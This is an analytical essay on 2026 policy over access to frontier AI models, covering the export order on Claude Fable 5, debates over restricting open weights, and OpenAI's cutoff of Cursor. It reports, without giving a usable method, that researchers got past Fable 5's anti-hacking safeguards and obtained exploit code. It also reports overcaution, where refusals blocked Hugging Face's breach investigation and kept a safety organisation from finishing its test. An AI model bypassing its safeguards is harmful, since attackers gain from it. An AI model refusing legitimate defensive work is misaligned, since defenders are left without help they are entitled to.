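Restrictions also keep out people who want to defend themselves. Axios reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after the safeguards on American models blocked its requests for help. Hugging Face could run GLM-5.2 without anyone's permission. Investigating an attack means studying hostile code and asking what it can do, which an attacker would also ask.

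Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stopped this attack could stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI calls this overstated, because a criminal group can change its methods within a week and a hospital cannot. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in SaferAI's test. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that its safeguards kept even a safety organisation from finishing the test.

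Hugging Face's experience is good evidence that safeguards can fail a legitimate user in an emergency, but it doesn't show that defenders gain more than attackers when a dangerous model becomes free to download. The safeguards in this case were also those on generally available models, and a company with vetted access to a less restricted model might have got the help it needed.

Anthropic has gradually given more defenders access. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that in August the company set aside $35 million in credits for open-source developers. In October Anthropic moved the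 Glasswing members into a broader programme, which has three levels of access and is open to applications from security teams.

Each added organisation makes the barrier harder to maintain. David Lindner, a security executive quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, thought that thousands of people at the first partner companies probably had access, and that this made a leak almost inevitable. A programme for hundreds of thousands of organisations would be closer to an ordinary API with strict identity checks than to a small group of trusted partners.

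### Keeping a model in-house

Anthropic could have refused all outside access to Mythos Preview. It would then have had no customers or contractors to supervise, and rivals could not have distilled the model. It would still have had to protect the weights from thieves and its own staff. It could have kept scanning open-source software and reporting what it found.

The open-source figures give some idea of how that would have worked, because Anthropic ran the model for those projects and sent maintainers the results. Only 12 percent of the reported flaws were known to be fixed by November. Mozilla used the model itself and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one release. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of access, since Mozilla has paid engineers, which many open-source projects lack. But a company that uses the model directly can ask follow-up questions, test fixes and search private code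 that it would hesitate to give Anthropic's staff.

Anthropic would also have given up the income from the model and had to recover its cost by using it internally, for example to help build the next model. Limited access kept some of that income, at a high price per token, and gave Anthropic evidence from dozens of large organisations about how the model performed on real software.

Keeping Mythos Preview entirely in-house would not have given defenders more time either, because Anthropic did not control its competitors' releases. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. Without access to Mythos Preview, Glasswing's partners would still have had many of those 10,000 flaws to find when each of these models arrived.

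## Licensing access by law: the June 2026 export order on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic decided for itself who could use Claude Mythos Preview. On 12 June 2026, however, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either of its next two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The United States had never before applied export controls to the use of an AI model. It withdrew these controls after 18 days.

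### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) dates the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, to 9 June. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that the order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

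Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government heard about it. Officials tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Its licence requirement covered foreign nationals anywhere, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

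Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it shut both models down for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that such checks are hard because many people reach a model through another company's sales platform or coding tool, which sends their requests on automatically. Even if Anthropic had a passport on file for every customer, it would not know who was using the customer's software. HSF Kramer adds that Anthropic later changed its privacy policy so it could collect users' citizenship, which might let it obey a similar order without a complete shutdown.

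The government relaxed the order in two steps. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter, dated 26 June, in which Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to the public the next day.

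### The government's reason and Anthropic's objection

The government has not published its evidence. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, who said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown how to get a working cyber weapon out of Fable, and that Anthropic refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department. He told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026).

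Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later repeated the tasks in Amazon's report with other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight models that Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

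Anthropic argued that no developer can prevent every narrow bypass, so recalling models over such bypasses would stop nearly all new releases. It also objected to the procedure. It wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe models, but under a statute with clear technical tests.

Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a great deal of money at stake, but anyone can download Kimi K2.7 and repeat that part of it. If the results are right, attackers could easily get elsewhere whatever the order denied them. The government's better argument was that a broader bypass of Fable 5 might follow, giving the public abilities that Anthropic thought too dangerous for general sale. A narrow bypass within days of the launch was some reason to fear this. But testers had spent thousands of hours before the launch looking for a general bypass and had not found one.

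In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), four members of Congress, two Democrats and two Republicans, asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether Commerce had tested them all against one standard.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

Commerce normally controls exports by publishing a list of items that need a licence. For this order it used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular item, starting immediately and without public comment. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler said that the letters, unlike licence applications, do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

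Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep American goods away from the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to use this regulation against every foreign person.

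The larger legal problem is whether anything was exported. American law treats the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. For example, an engineer who shows a foreign colleague a secret chip design has exported it. Rozenshtein considers how this rule might apply to a model's weights, its answers, or any use of it.

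Weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself. But Anthropic's customers never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect the company's foreign staff, some of whom might be needed to repair the safeguards. Some of the model's answers could also qualify, because the law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Instructions for building a hacking tool might meet that definition, but the order also barred foreigners from asking for information that would not, such as a recipe.

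Commerce therefore had to treat access as an export, although BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export. Mayer Brown points out that those opinions were still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to such use, which suggests that House members thought existing law did not cover it.

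Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best available reply, that foreigners can distil a model they have access to. The essay compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can laboriously work back from object code, the version of a program that the machine runs, to something like the source code, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover object code. By the same reasoning, the essay argues, a model's answers should not count as a release just because someone could use them to distil the model.

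This argument is persuasive about the wording of the regulations. Distillation is also more than a theoretical possibility, since Anthropic has complained of campaigns involving many millions of exchanges. But the reported reason for the order was a bypass of the cybersecurity safeguards, and an order aimed at distillation would not have needed to cover individual subscribers such as a nurse in Toronto.

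Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew the order a week later. No court appears to have decided whether answering a prompt is an export, and BIS could send another such letter at any time.

### What the order achieved

The order was fully effective for the two models it named. No customer had a copy of the weights, so nobody could use the models after Anthropic switched the service off. The studios never had this kind of control over DeCSS, nor did Meta over LLaMA.

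Anthropic also gave the government much of what it wanted. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. It promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help with the testing, and computing power. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary scheme. OpenAI had already limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request, and said this should be a short-term step.

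The order had no obvious security benefit. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout, and the defenders who had been using Mythos 5 lost it for two weeks. Security researchers and executives from companies including Adobe and Zoom called the ban "dangerous" for this reason, according to *Cyber security experts warn White House of ‘dangerous’ Anthropic ban* (The Independent, 2026). By 12 July, Willison (2026) considered GPT-5.6 Sol clearly in the same class as Fable.

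Z.ai took advantage of the shutdown by releasing GLM-5.2, a weaker model than Fable 5. It gave its own subscribers access on 13 June and published the weights on 16 June. *Zhipu Doubles Down on Open Access as Beijing Considers Closing the Door* (Park, 2026) quotes the download page's promise of "technical access without borders". *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) calls the release the market's response to the order. Z.ai may have written the slogan in response, but it must have trained the model long before 12 June.

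There is no good evidence that the order made users move to Chinese models. Fortune (2026) reported on 16 June that the four most used models on OpenRouter the week before were all Chinese, but that week was nearly over when Lutnick's letter arrived. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2 percent of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among its top models in 2026, so the shift was already well under way. OpenRouter also attracts developers who like to switch between models, and its figures exclude companies that buy directly from Anthropic or a large cloud provider. The easiest substitute for Fable 5 was another American closed model, such as Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic kept running.

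The order may also have gradually weakened customers' trust. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model free of "the risk of export controls", and that Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised its customers to use open-weight models so that they could control their own fate. Both companies had a commercial interest in saying this, but a foreign hospital or bank that lost access to Fable 5 on a Friday evening has an obvious reason to keep a second model ready. It could do that without cancelling its Claude subscription, so the change might not show up in usage figures.

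### The controls on encryption

The US government had tried to license access to software before. Until 1996 it classed strong encryption programs as munitions and required a licence to export them. Intelligence agencies did not want foreigners to have messages the agencies could not read. In late 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's export regulations, which Lutnick used thirty years later.

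Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote an encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991 and gave it away. Somebody put it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. Meanwhile, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, because the export rules did not apply to printed material. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned printed source code for a later version and turned it back into a working program.

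Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, challenged the controls in court in 1995. He wanted to publish an encryption method he had written, called Snuffle, but officials had told him he needed a licence. A federal judge accepted that source code is speech and found the licensing system unconstitutional, and in May 1999 two of three appeals judges agreed. The full appeals court then withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing. Bernstein's victory therefore never became a binding precedent, although another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

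Software companies wanted the controls gone for commercial reasons. For years they could easily export only products with short keys, typically 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French student using about 120 workstations tried enough of them to break a message from the export version of Netscape's browser in eight days. American customers could have a 128-bit key, and each extra bit doubles the work of trying every value. Foreign companies were free to sell strong encryption everywhere, and a 1999 survey at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries.

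In January 2000 the government gave up most of the system. Companies could export strong encryption to most customers after a single technical review, and anyone could put source code on the internet after notifying the government. The controls had failed because the mathematics was public, a small team anywhere could turn it into a program, and any personal computer could run that program. They still delayed the ordinary use of strong encryption abroad for most of a decade, because most people used whatever encryption came with their browser.

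Frontier models differ on nearly all of these points. Researchers publish many methods, but training a leading model takes a data centre. At about 1,500 bytes per 3,000-character page, printing Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would take about a billion pages. People can download K3 instead, but they still need a rack of expensive chips to run it well. PGP was useful only because people had their own copies, whereas a hosted model such as Fable 5 never leaves its owner's servers.

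Bernstein's constitutional argument may also be weaker for models. Source code helped persuade judges that it was speech because programmers read it to learn how a method works, but nobody can read a trillion weights that way. Congress can also restrict code even when it counts as speech, as the DeCSS case showed.

The comparison holds much better for an open-weight model small enough to run on one machine. It also holds for the commercial side of the dispute, since American companies again complained that their government was sending customers to foreign rivals.

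### Rules that spare what is already public

The US government had tried to bring models under export law before the order on Fable 5. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that required a licence to export the weights of the largest closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises the rule's broad exclusion for published weights, which left most open development outside the controls. The rule also exempted closed models less capable than the best open-weight model, so each strong open release would have reduced the number of controlled models. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before it had much effect.

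China drafted its own controls in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they cover 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model on servers abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website or an API. Technology already public would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get a simplified licence.

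| Measure | What needs a licence | Use through an API | Published models |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rule, January 2025 (rescinded) | Weights of the largest closed models | Not covered | Exempt |
| US order, June 2026 (withdrawn) | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Covered | Neither model was published |
| Chinese draft, October 2026 | 23 listed technologies | Not covered | Exempt if already public |

Even a simplified licence would give Beijing a say over the next Kimi or GLM before its release. Chinese leaders seem to want both openness and control. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that in a July speech in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping urged his audience to encourage open source and also called for laws, monitoring and early warning systems to keep AI secure.

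### The dispute over restricting open weights

Kimi K3's debut in July 2026 started an argument in Washington about whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models, or open weights in general. The administration was reportedly considering a ban on K3 and similar models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) describes both companies warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open weights. Sacks called this kind of conduct regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors.

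Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued that nobody can govern open weights and that they discourage investment in new models. If private investors cannot earn back the cost of a frontier model because a free one soon follows, he said, only the state will pay for it. He called the result "full AI communism" and a "dystopian hellscape". He also discussed how officials might scare regulated businesses away from Chinese models by creating uncertainty, without a ban. The AI Daily Brief presents this as a prediction, but Shopifreaks' *OpenAI strategy lead pushes for regulatory pressure on Chinese open-weight models* (2026), citing TechCrunch, says he recommended it and then took it back.

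*Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) replies that Ball cannot claim both that the frontier is valuable and that free models will end the investment needed to reach it. It argues that free models do little harm if customers still pay for the best model, and that the best model was not worth its price if they stop paying.

This reply overlooks that a model, like many inventions, can be worth far more to the public than its developer collects, so investors may spend too little on it. In the earlier formula for an owner's return, a shorter lag can make a useful model lose money. But Ball's prediction has not come true so far. Graylin and Rosenwasser put large technology companies' spending on AI infrastructure at roughly $725 billion for 2026, a year in which open-weight models were only a few months behind.

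Technology companies responded on 24 July in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argue that open weights let a small business or university build on an advanced model without training one, and keep customers from depending on a single supplier. They admit that a developer cannot control weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace, but say that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders cannot see. They defend distillation as a normal technique and want narrow legal remedies for unlawful copying.

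Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August, including OpenAI, which signed late. Many of them profit from free models. Nvidia sells the chips that run the models, cloud companies rent out the machines, and businesses such as DoorDash save money by using the models. The signatories have as much of a commercial interest as the closed developers do, though this does not make their argument wrong.

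Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later in *Our position on open-weights models* that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful models and use them for war or repression, which he noted it could do without publishing anything. He also feared that criminals would use open weights for cyberattacks or biological weapons. He argued that banning American businesses from using the models would not help, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning such attacks.

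Amodei proposed keeping advanced chips from China, acting against large-scale distillation, and testing all sufficiently capable models before release, open or closed. He disputed the signatories' claim that wide access helps defenders. He thought a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while a vaccine would take years to reach everyone.

Amodei's point about biology is strong, because nobody can patch the human body the way Mozilla patches Firefox. But mandatory tests could effectively ban some open-weight models, because users can remove the good filters that would let a closed model with the same dangerous knowledge pass. He mentions research on training methods that might solve this, and Moonshot's decision to cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro is a cruder attempt. The measures he supports would also make it harder to compete with Anthropic, although he says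 protection from competition has never been his goal.

Others took a similar middle position. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes requiring any model, wherever it comes from, to pass safety tests before companies can sell it in the United States. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea but says there is no reason to exempt open models from rules on risk.

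While threatening sanctions over covert distillation, the administration also declared its support for open weights. On 4 August it showed the leading developers its framework for testing new models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that American open-weight models are exempt and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Xinhua adds that open models might lose the exemption if they make a leap in capability. The exemption is odd from a safety point of view, because open models, unlike closed ones, cannot be withdrawn after release. It makes more sense while open models are weaker, and a joint British and American evaluation in July had found K3 well below the frontier in hacking.

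By December Washington had not banned Chinese open-weight models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two narrower proposals that were before Congress in October. One would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. The other would apply the same restriction to the Defense Department and also cover "derivative models", such as a fine-tuned or distilled version of Qwen. A software company that sells to both the army and the public might then drop Chinese models from all its products, since keeping two versions of a product is expensive.

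### What a lasting licence would have to control

Chips are the easiest to control, because they are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. Amodei thinks China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. But chips can be smuggled. American and Singaporean authorities have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. China is also making its own chips. *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*, from Tom's Hardware, says Z.ai purportedly trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Huawei's chips. If so, the chip controls did not stop a Chinese company from getting to about six months behind the frontier, though they may well have made it more expensive.

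A company can also rent chips without importing any, so a licensing system has to cover data centres. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule tries to cover them. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that overseas data centres must investigate who owns or controls their customers. Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, because Commerce thinks buyers there are unusually likely to pass the chips on. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) adds that data centres serving Chinese companies have to identify the end users. A shell company with a respectable owner may still get through, but large training runs need thousands of chips for weeks, which is harder to hide than a single order.

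Neither kind of control affects a model that is already on the internet. To restrict one, a government would have to regulate hosting. Most people who use Kimi K3 rent it from a cloud company, and the United States could require American hosts to check their customers or refuse to offer certain models. ICLE's *You Can't Export Control the Future* argues that such points of access will matter more in the long run than chips. Rules for hosts would stop a careless amateur but not a foreign intelligence service with its own servers, and hosts in other countries would accept the customers that American hosts turned away. The rules would also become less effective each year as smaller models improve, because a model that fits on a gaming computer needs no host.

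The remaining option is for the United States and China to agree on what their companies may publish. China already requires a security assessment before companies offer a model to the public, and Graylin and Rosenwasser say more than 700 models had completed the associated filing by the end of 2025. The United States has voluntary tests. Amodei thinks the two governments might cooperate at least on biological weapons, since an epidemic would threaten both.

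To reach an agreement, Washington and Beijing would first need tests that both trusted, and each would worry that the other was keeping a stronger model in secret. Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate* also reports that Beijing has promised to retaliate if Washington sanctions Chinese AI companies. But a narrow agreement would only have to keep a few dangerous abilities out of published weights, without settling who leads in AI. It would have to take effect before the first model with those abilities came out, because neither government could take the files back afterwards.

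## Cutting off a customer: OpenAI and Cursor

The order on Claude Fable 5 led Anthropic to cut off every customer at once, but a developer can also decide to cut off just one. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a popular tool for writing software with AI, because a rival had bought the company. OpenAI reversed the decision in December, before Cursor lost any of the models it already offered.

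Cursor depended on companies it competed with. According to Semafor, programmers paid Cursor a monthly subscription to use models from developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and Cursor paid those developers for the computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic also sold their own coding tools, Codex and Claude Code. SpaceX joined the competition in February 2026 by absorbing xAI, which makes the Grok models. Fortune (2026) reported in June that SpaceX would buy Cursor's parent company, Anysphere, for $60 billion in stock. SpaceX completed the purchase on 14 August.

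### The notice and its reversal

OpenAI gave notice two weeks later. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that its contract allowed it to cancel for a limited time after a change of control (a change in who owns the customer). OpenAI proposed to end access on 12 November, giving Cursor about eleven weeks, the longest notice the contract allowed. Cursor could keep using the existing models until then, but OpenAI would not supply new ones, including Astra, its next model.

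OpenAI said it did not trust Cursor's new owner, SpaceX, to respect its terms of service. Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. According to *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), an analysis by the market research firm IDC, the admission was about distillation, meaning that xAI had trained Grok on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Owning Cursor could give SpaceX a large new supply of outputs from OpenAI's models as they write, debug and review code. Nobody had accused Cursor itself of misusing these outputs.

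OpenAI also had a commercial motive. IDC argues that withdrawing the models would help Codex, because Cursor was one of the best alternatives to Codex for using them. IDC thinks OpenAI was willing to give up revenue from Cursor to control how its best models reach programmers.

The notice still let programmers use OpenAI's models in Cursor if they opened their own OpenAI account and entered its API key, a code that identifies the account and lets OpenAI bill it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* lists features this would not cover, including autocompletion and the agents that work in the background on Cursor's servers. Users would also pay for each request on top of any ChatGPT subscription. OpenAI would gain a direct contract with each user, which IDC thinks would make it easier to trace misuse and enforce the terms.

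European law offered Cursor's users little help. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that the EU's rules on switching cloud providers protect customers who want to leave a supplier, but not those whose supplier cuts them off. Nobody had ruled on whether the rules cover a model's API.

OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived on 12 November. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that the two companies announced a new agreement on 2 December. SpaceX had just renamed Cursor "Grok Build", and the tool now offers OpenAI's whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI's refusal to supply new models seems to have been the only part of the notice that took effect, and the new agreement ended it within weeks of Astra's release.

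OpenAI said the agreement also includes stronger protections around the use of its models and their outputs. If those protections stop SpaceX from training Grok on the outputs, OpenAI got what it had said it wanted and kept the customer. The reversal is therefore only weak evidence that OpenAI needed Cursor more than Cursor needed OpenAI.

An earlier cut-off was much more abrupt. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf, another coding tool, Anthropic withdrew nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than five days' notice. OpenAI's purchase later fell through.

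### Why Cursor could manage without OpenAI

Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell said OpenAI's models accounted for only about 5 percent of the company's traffic. No independent figure seems to be available, and Truell had an interest in making the loss look small. OpenAI's models could also have handled a larger share of the most difficult work.

Cursor had several substitutes for OpenAI's models, including Claude. Although Anthropic also competes with SpaceX, it promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor within hours of OpenAI's announcement, according to a report carried by Euronext. IDC suspects that Anthropic treated Cursor better than Windsurf because Anthropic gets computing power from SpaceX.

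Cursor had also built its own Composer models on an open-weight model. In March 2026 Moonshot AI confirmed reports that Composer 2 was based on its Kimi K2.5. According to Moonshot's statement, quoted in Willison (2026), Cursor continued the model's pre-training and then used a large amount of compute for reinforcement learning. Cursor did this on the servers of Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under a commercial agreement. According to Kilo, which makes another coding tool, Cursor used Kimi K2.5 again for Composer 2.5, and 85 percent of the compute went into the additional training.

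Kimi K2.5 therefore saved Cursor from training a large model from scratch, but Cursor still had to spend heavily to make it good at programming. Cursor's records of which AI suggestions programmers accepted or rejected probably helped.

The third substitute came from the new owner. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that SpaceX's AI division had trained Grok 4.5 alongside Cursor and was offering it on all of Cursor's plans, though not yet in the EU. When it announced the purchase, Cursor said it would have access to the world's largest fleet of AI chips. IDC thought the next version, Grok 4.6, was better at coding than its reputation suggested and noted that many Cursor users had adopted it.

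The cut-off never happened, although Kilo wrote before the deadline that Cursor had survived it because of Composer. With Claude and Grok available, Cursor would probably have survived a cut-off without Composer too. The open-weight model mattered more in the spring, when Cursor was still independent and had no frontier laboratory behind it. Its two most important suppliers were selling competing tools. Composer gave Cursor a model that neither supplier could withdraw, and may have helped it get a better price from SpaceX.

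Cursor's business doesn't seem to have suffered much from the notice. *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, cites a SpaceX filing showing $608 million in revenue from Cursor between 14 August and the end of September. That is an annual rate of about $4.6 billion, more than twice the $2 billion that the investor Tunguz gave for Cursor when SpaceX first arranged the deal in the spring. But OpenAI's existing models were still available in those weeks, so the figure does not show how many subscribers would have left without them.

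### Why most customers pay more for closed models

If Cursor could build a successful product on a free model, it is surprising that more companies do not use one. Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue studied this in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), using benchmark scores and data on prices and usage from the marketplace OpenRouter. They found that closed models handled about 80 percent of tokens, although these models cost six times as much as open ones on average and performed only modestly better. If that price ratio held for all tokens, closed models would have received about 96 percent of spending.

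Nagle and Yue then looked for cases in which customers used a closed model even though an open one was cheaper and did better on the benchmarks. They calculated that moving all of this use to the better open model would cut average prices by more than 70 percent. Extrapolating to the whole market, they estimated that customers would have saved $24.8 billion in 2025.

The estimate is probably too high. It treats benchmark scores as a measure of what customers want, but open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. It also leaves out the cost of switching and assumes that someone has enough chips to serve the extra customers at the old price. OpenRouter is also a small part of the market, and its users may not resemble customers such as banks and hospitals.

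Usage on OpenRouter has since changed a lot. Graylin and Rosenwasser's figure of about 61 percent for Chinese open-weight models in 2026 covers only the marketplace's top models, so it is not directly comparable with Nagle and Yue's 80 percent for closed ones. But the difference in method alone can't explain such a large shift. Changing models on OpenRouter takes only a few clicks, and many customers moved once the free models improved.

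Customers can abandon a closed model just as quickly. Tunguz reports that use of xAI's models on OpenRouter grew to almost 6 trillion tokens a week by November 2025, close to that of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and had collapsed by the following April.

Large companies have moved less toward open models. Menlo Ventures surveyed American businesses in late 2025 and estimated that open models accounted for 11 percent of their AI use, down from 19 percent a year earlier. The survey is now old, and Menlo has an interest in the result because it is an investor in Anthropic.

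Usage figures also undercount the work done by models with an open-weight base. A programmer who selects Composer appears to be using Cursor's proprietary model, although it began as Kimi K2.5.

#### The cost of a wrong answer

The price of a model is often a small part of the cost of using it. Suppose a closed model charges $5 for a programming task and succeeds 80 percent of the time, while an open one charges $1 and succeeds 60 percent of the time. An engineer has to do the failed tasks by hand, at a cost of $50 each. Then the average cost of a task is:

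closed model: $5 + (20% × $50) = $15

open model: $1 + (40% × $50) = $21

The closed model is cheaper overall even though it costs five times as much to run. The open model would become cheaper if its success rate rose above 72 percent. On easy tasks both models may succeed almost every time, so price matters more. This fits DoorDash's decision to give its lower-level work to Kimi.

#### Conversations and tools that do not transfer

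A customer who tries to change models faces other difficulties. *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*, an article from Mozilla AI, describes one that affects long tasks. As an AI agent works, it produces hidden reasoning that helps it with later steps. OpenAI either stores this reasoning on its own servers or gives the customer an encrypted copy to send back with the next request. Anthropic and Google also encrypt their models' reasoning. The customer can keep the encrypted copy but cannot read it or use it with another company's model.

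A model can perform much better when it keeps its earlier reasoning. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model has to work out unfamiliar puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent without that reasoning. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning between steps and automatically condensed long conversations, the model scored 38.3 percent and used a sixth as many output tokens. A customer who switches models in the middle of a task can pass on a written summary, but the new model doesn't receive the rest of the old model's reasoning.

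Mozilla AI makes software for using several suppliers' models, so it benefits if customers worry about this. The problem is small for many customers, because they can finish the current task with the old model and start the next with another. It is more serious when a supplier also stores a customer's long-term records. Kilo notes that when OpenAI closed its older Assistants API in August 2026, customers had to export their saved conversations by hand.

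The tools around a model also make it harder to switch. A coding agent needs a harness, the software that gives the model files to read, runs its commands and manages what stays in its limited memory. Developers increasingly train a model together with their own harness, so the model may perform worse in another one. A company that has built its procedures around Claude Code would have to test and adjust many of them before moving to Kimi.

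Competitors have good reason to make such moves easier. The terminal version of Grok Build can import a user's Claude Code settings and continue earlier sessions from Claude Code or Codex. AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) adds that it supports models from Anthropic and Google and several open-weight ones. Someone who works mainly in a tool like this can change models easily but depends more on the tool.

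#### Support and Chinese suppliers

Many businesses also want a supplier that will keep the service running and accept responsibility when it fails. A hosting company can provide some of this for an open-weight model, much as Red Hat sells support for free software. But the host usually did not train the model, so it may be unable to explain or correct a fault in it.

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, which worries some American and European companies. Running these models on American servers keeps the companies' data out of China, but it doesn't rule out hidden faults or political bias in the weights. The proposal in Congress to keep "derivative models" out of the Defense Department's supply chain might still cover Composer, since Cursor built it on a Chinese model. A company that sells software to the department could avoid this legal risk by choosing Claude or GPT.

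### What revenue and share prices show

Customers' spending on closed models is good evidence that many buyers valued these models more than the free ones available at the time. It is weaker evidence that the demand will last, because most customers can leave within months if a free model becomes good enough for their work. Developers also have to recover the cost of each new model before they make a profit on it.

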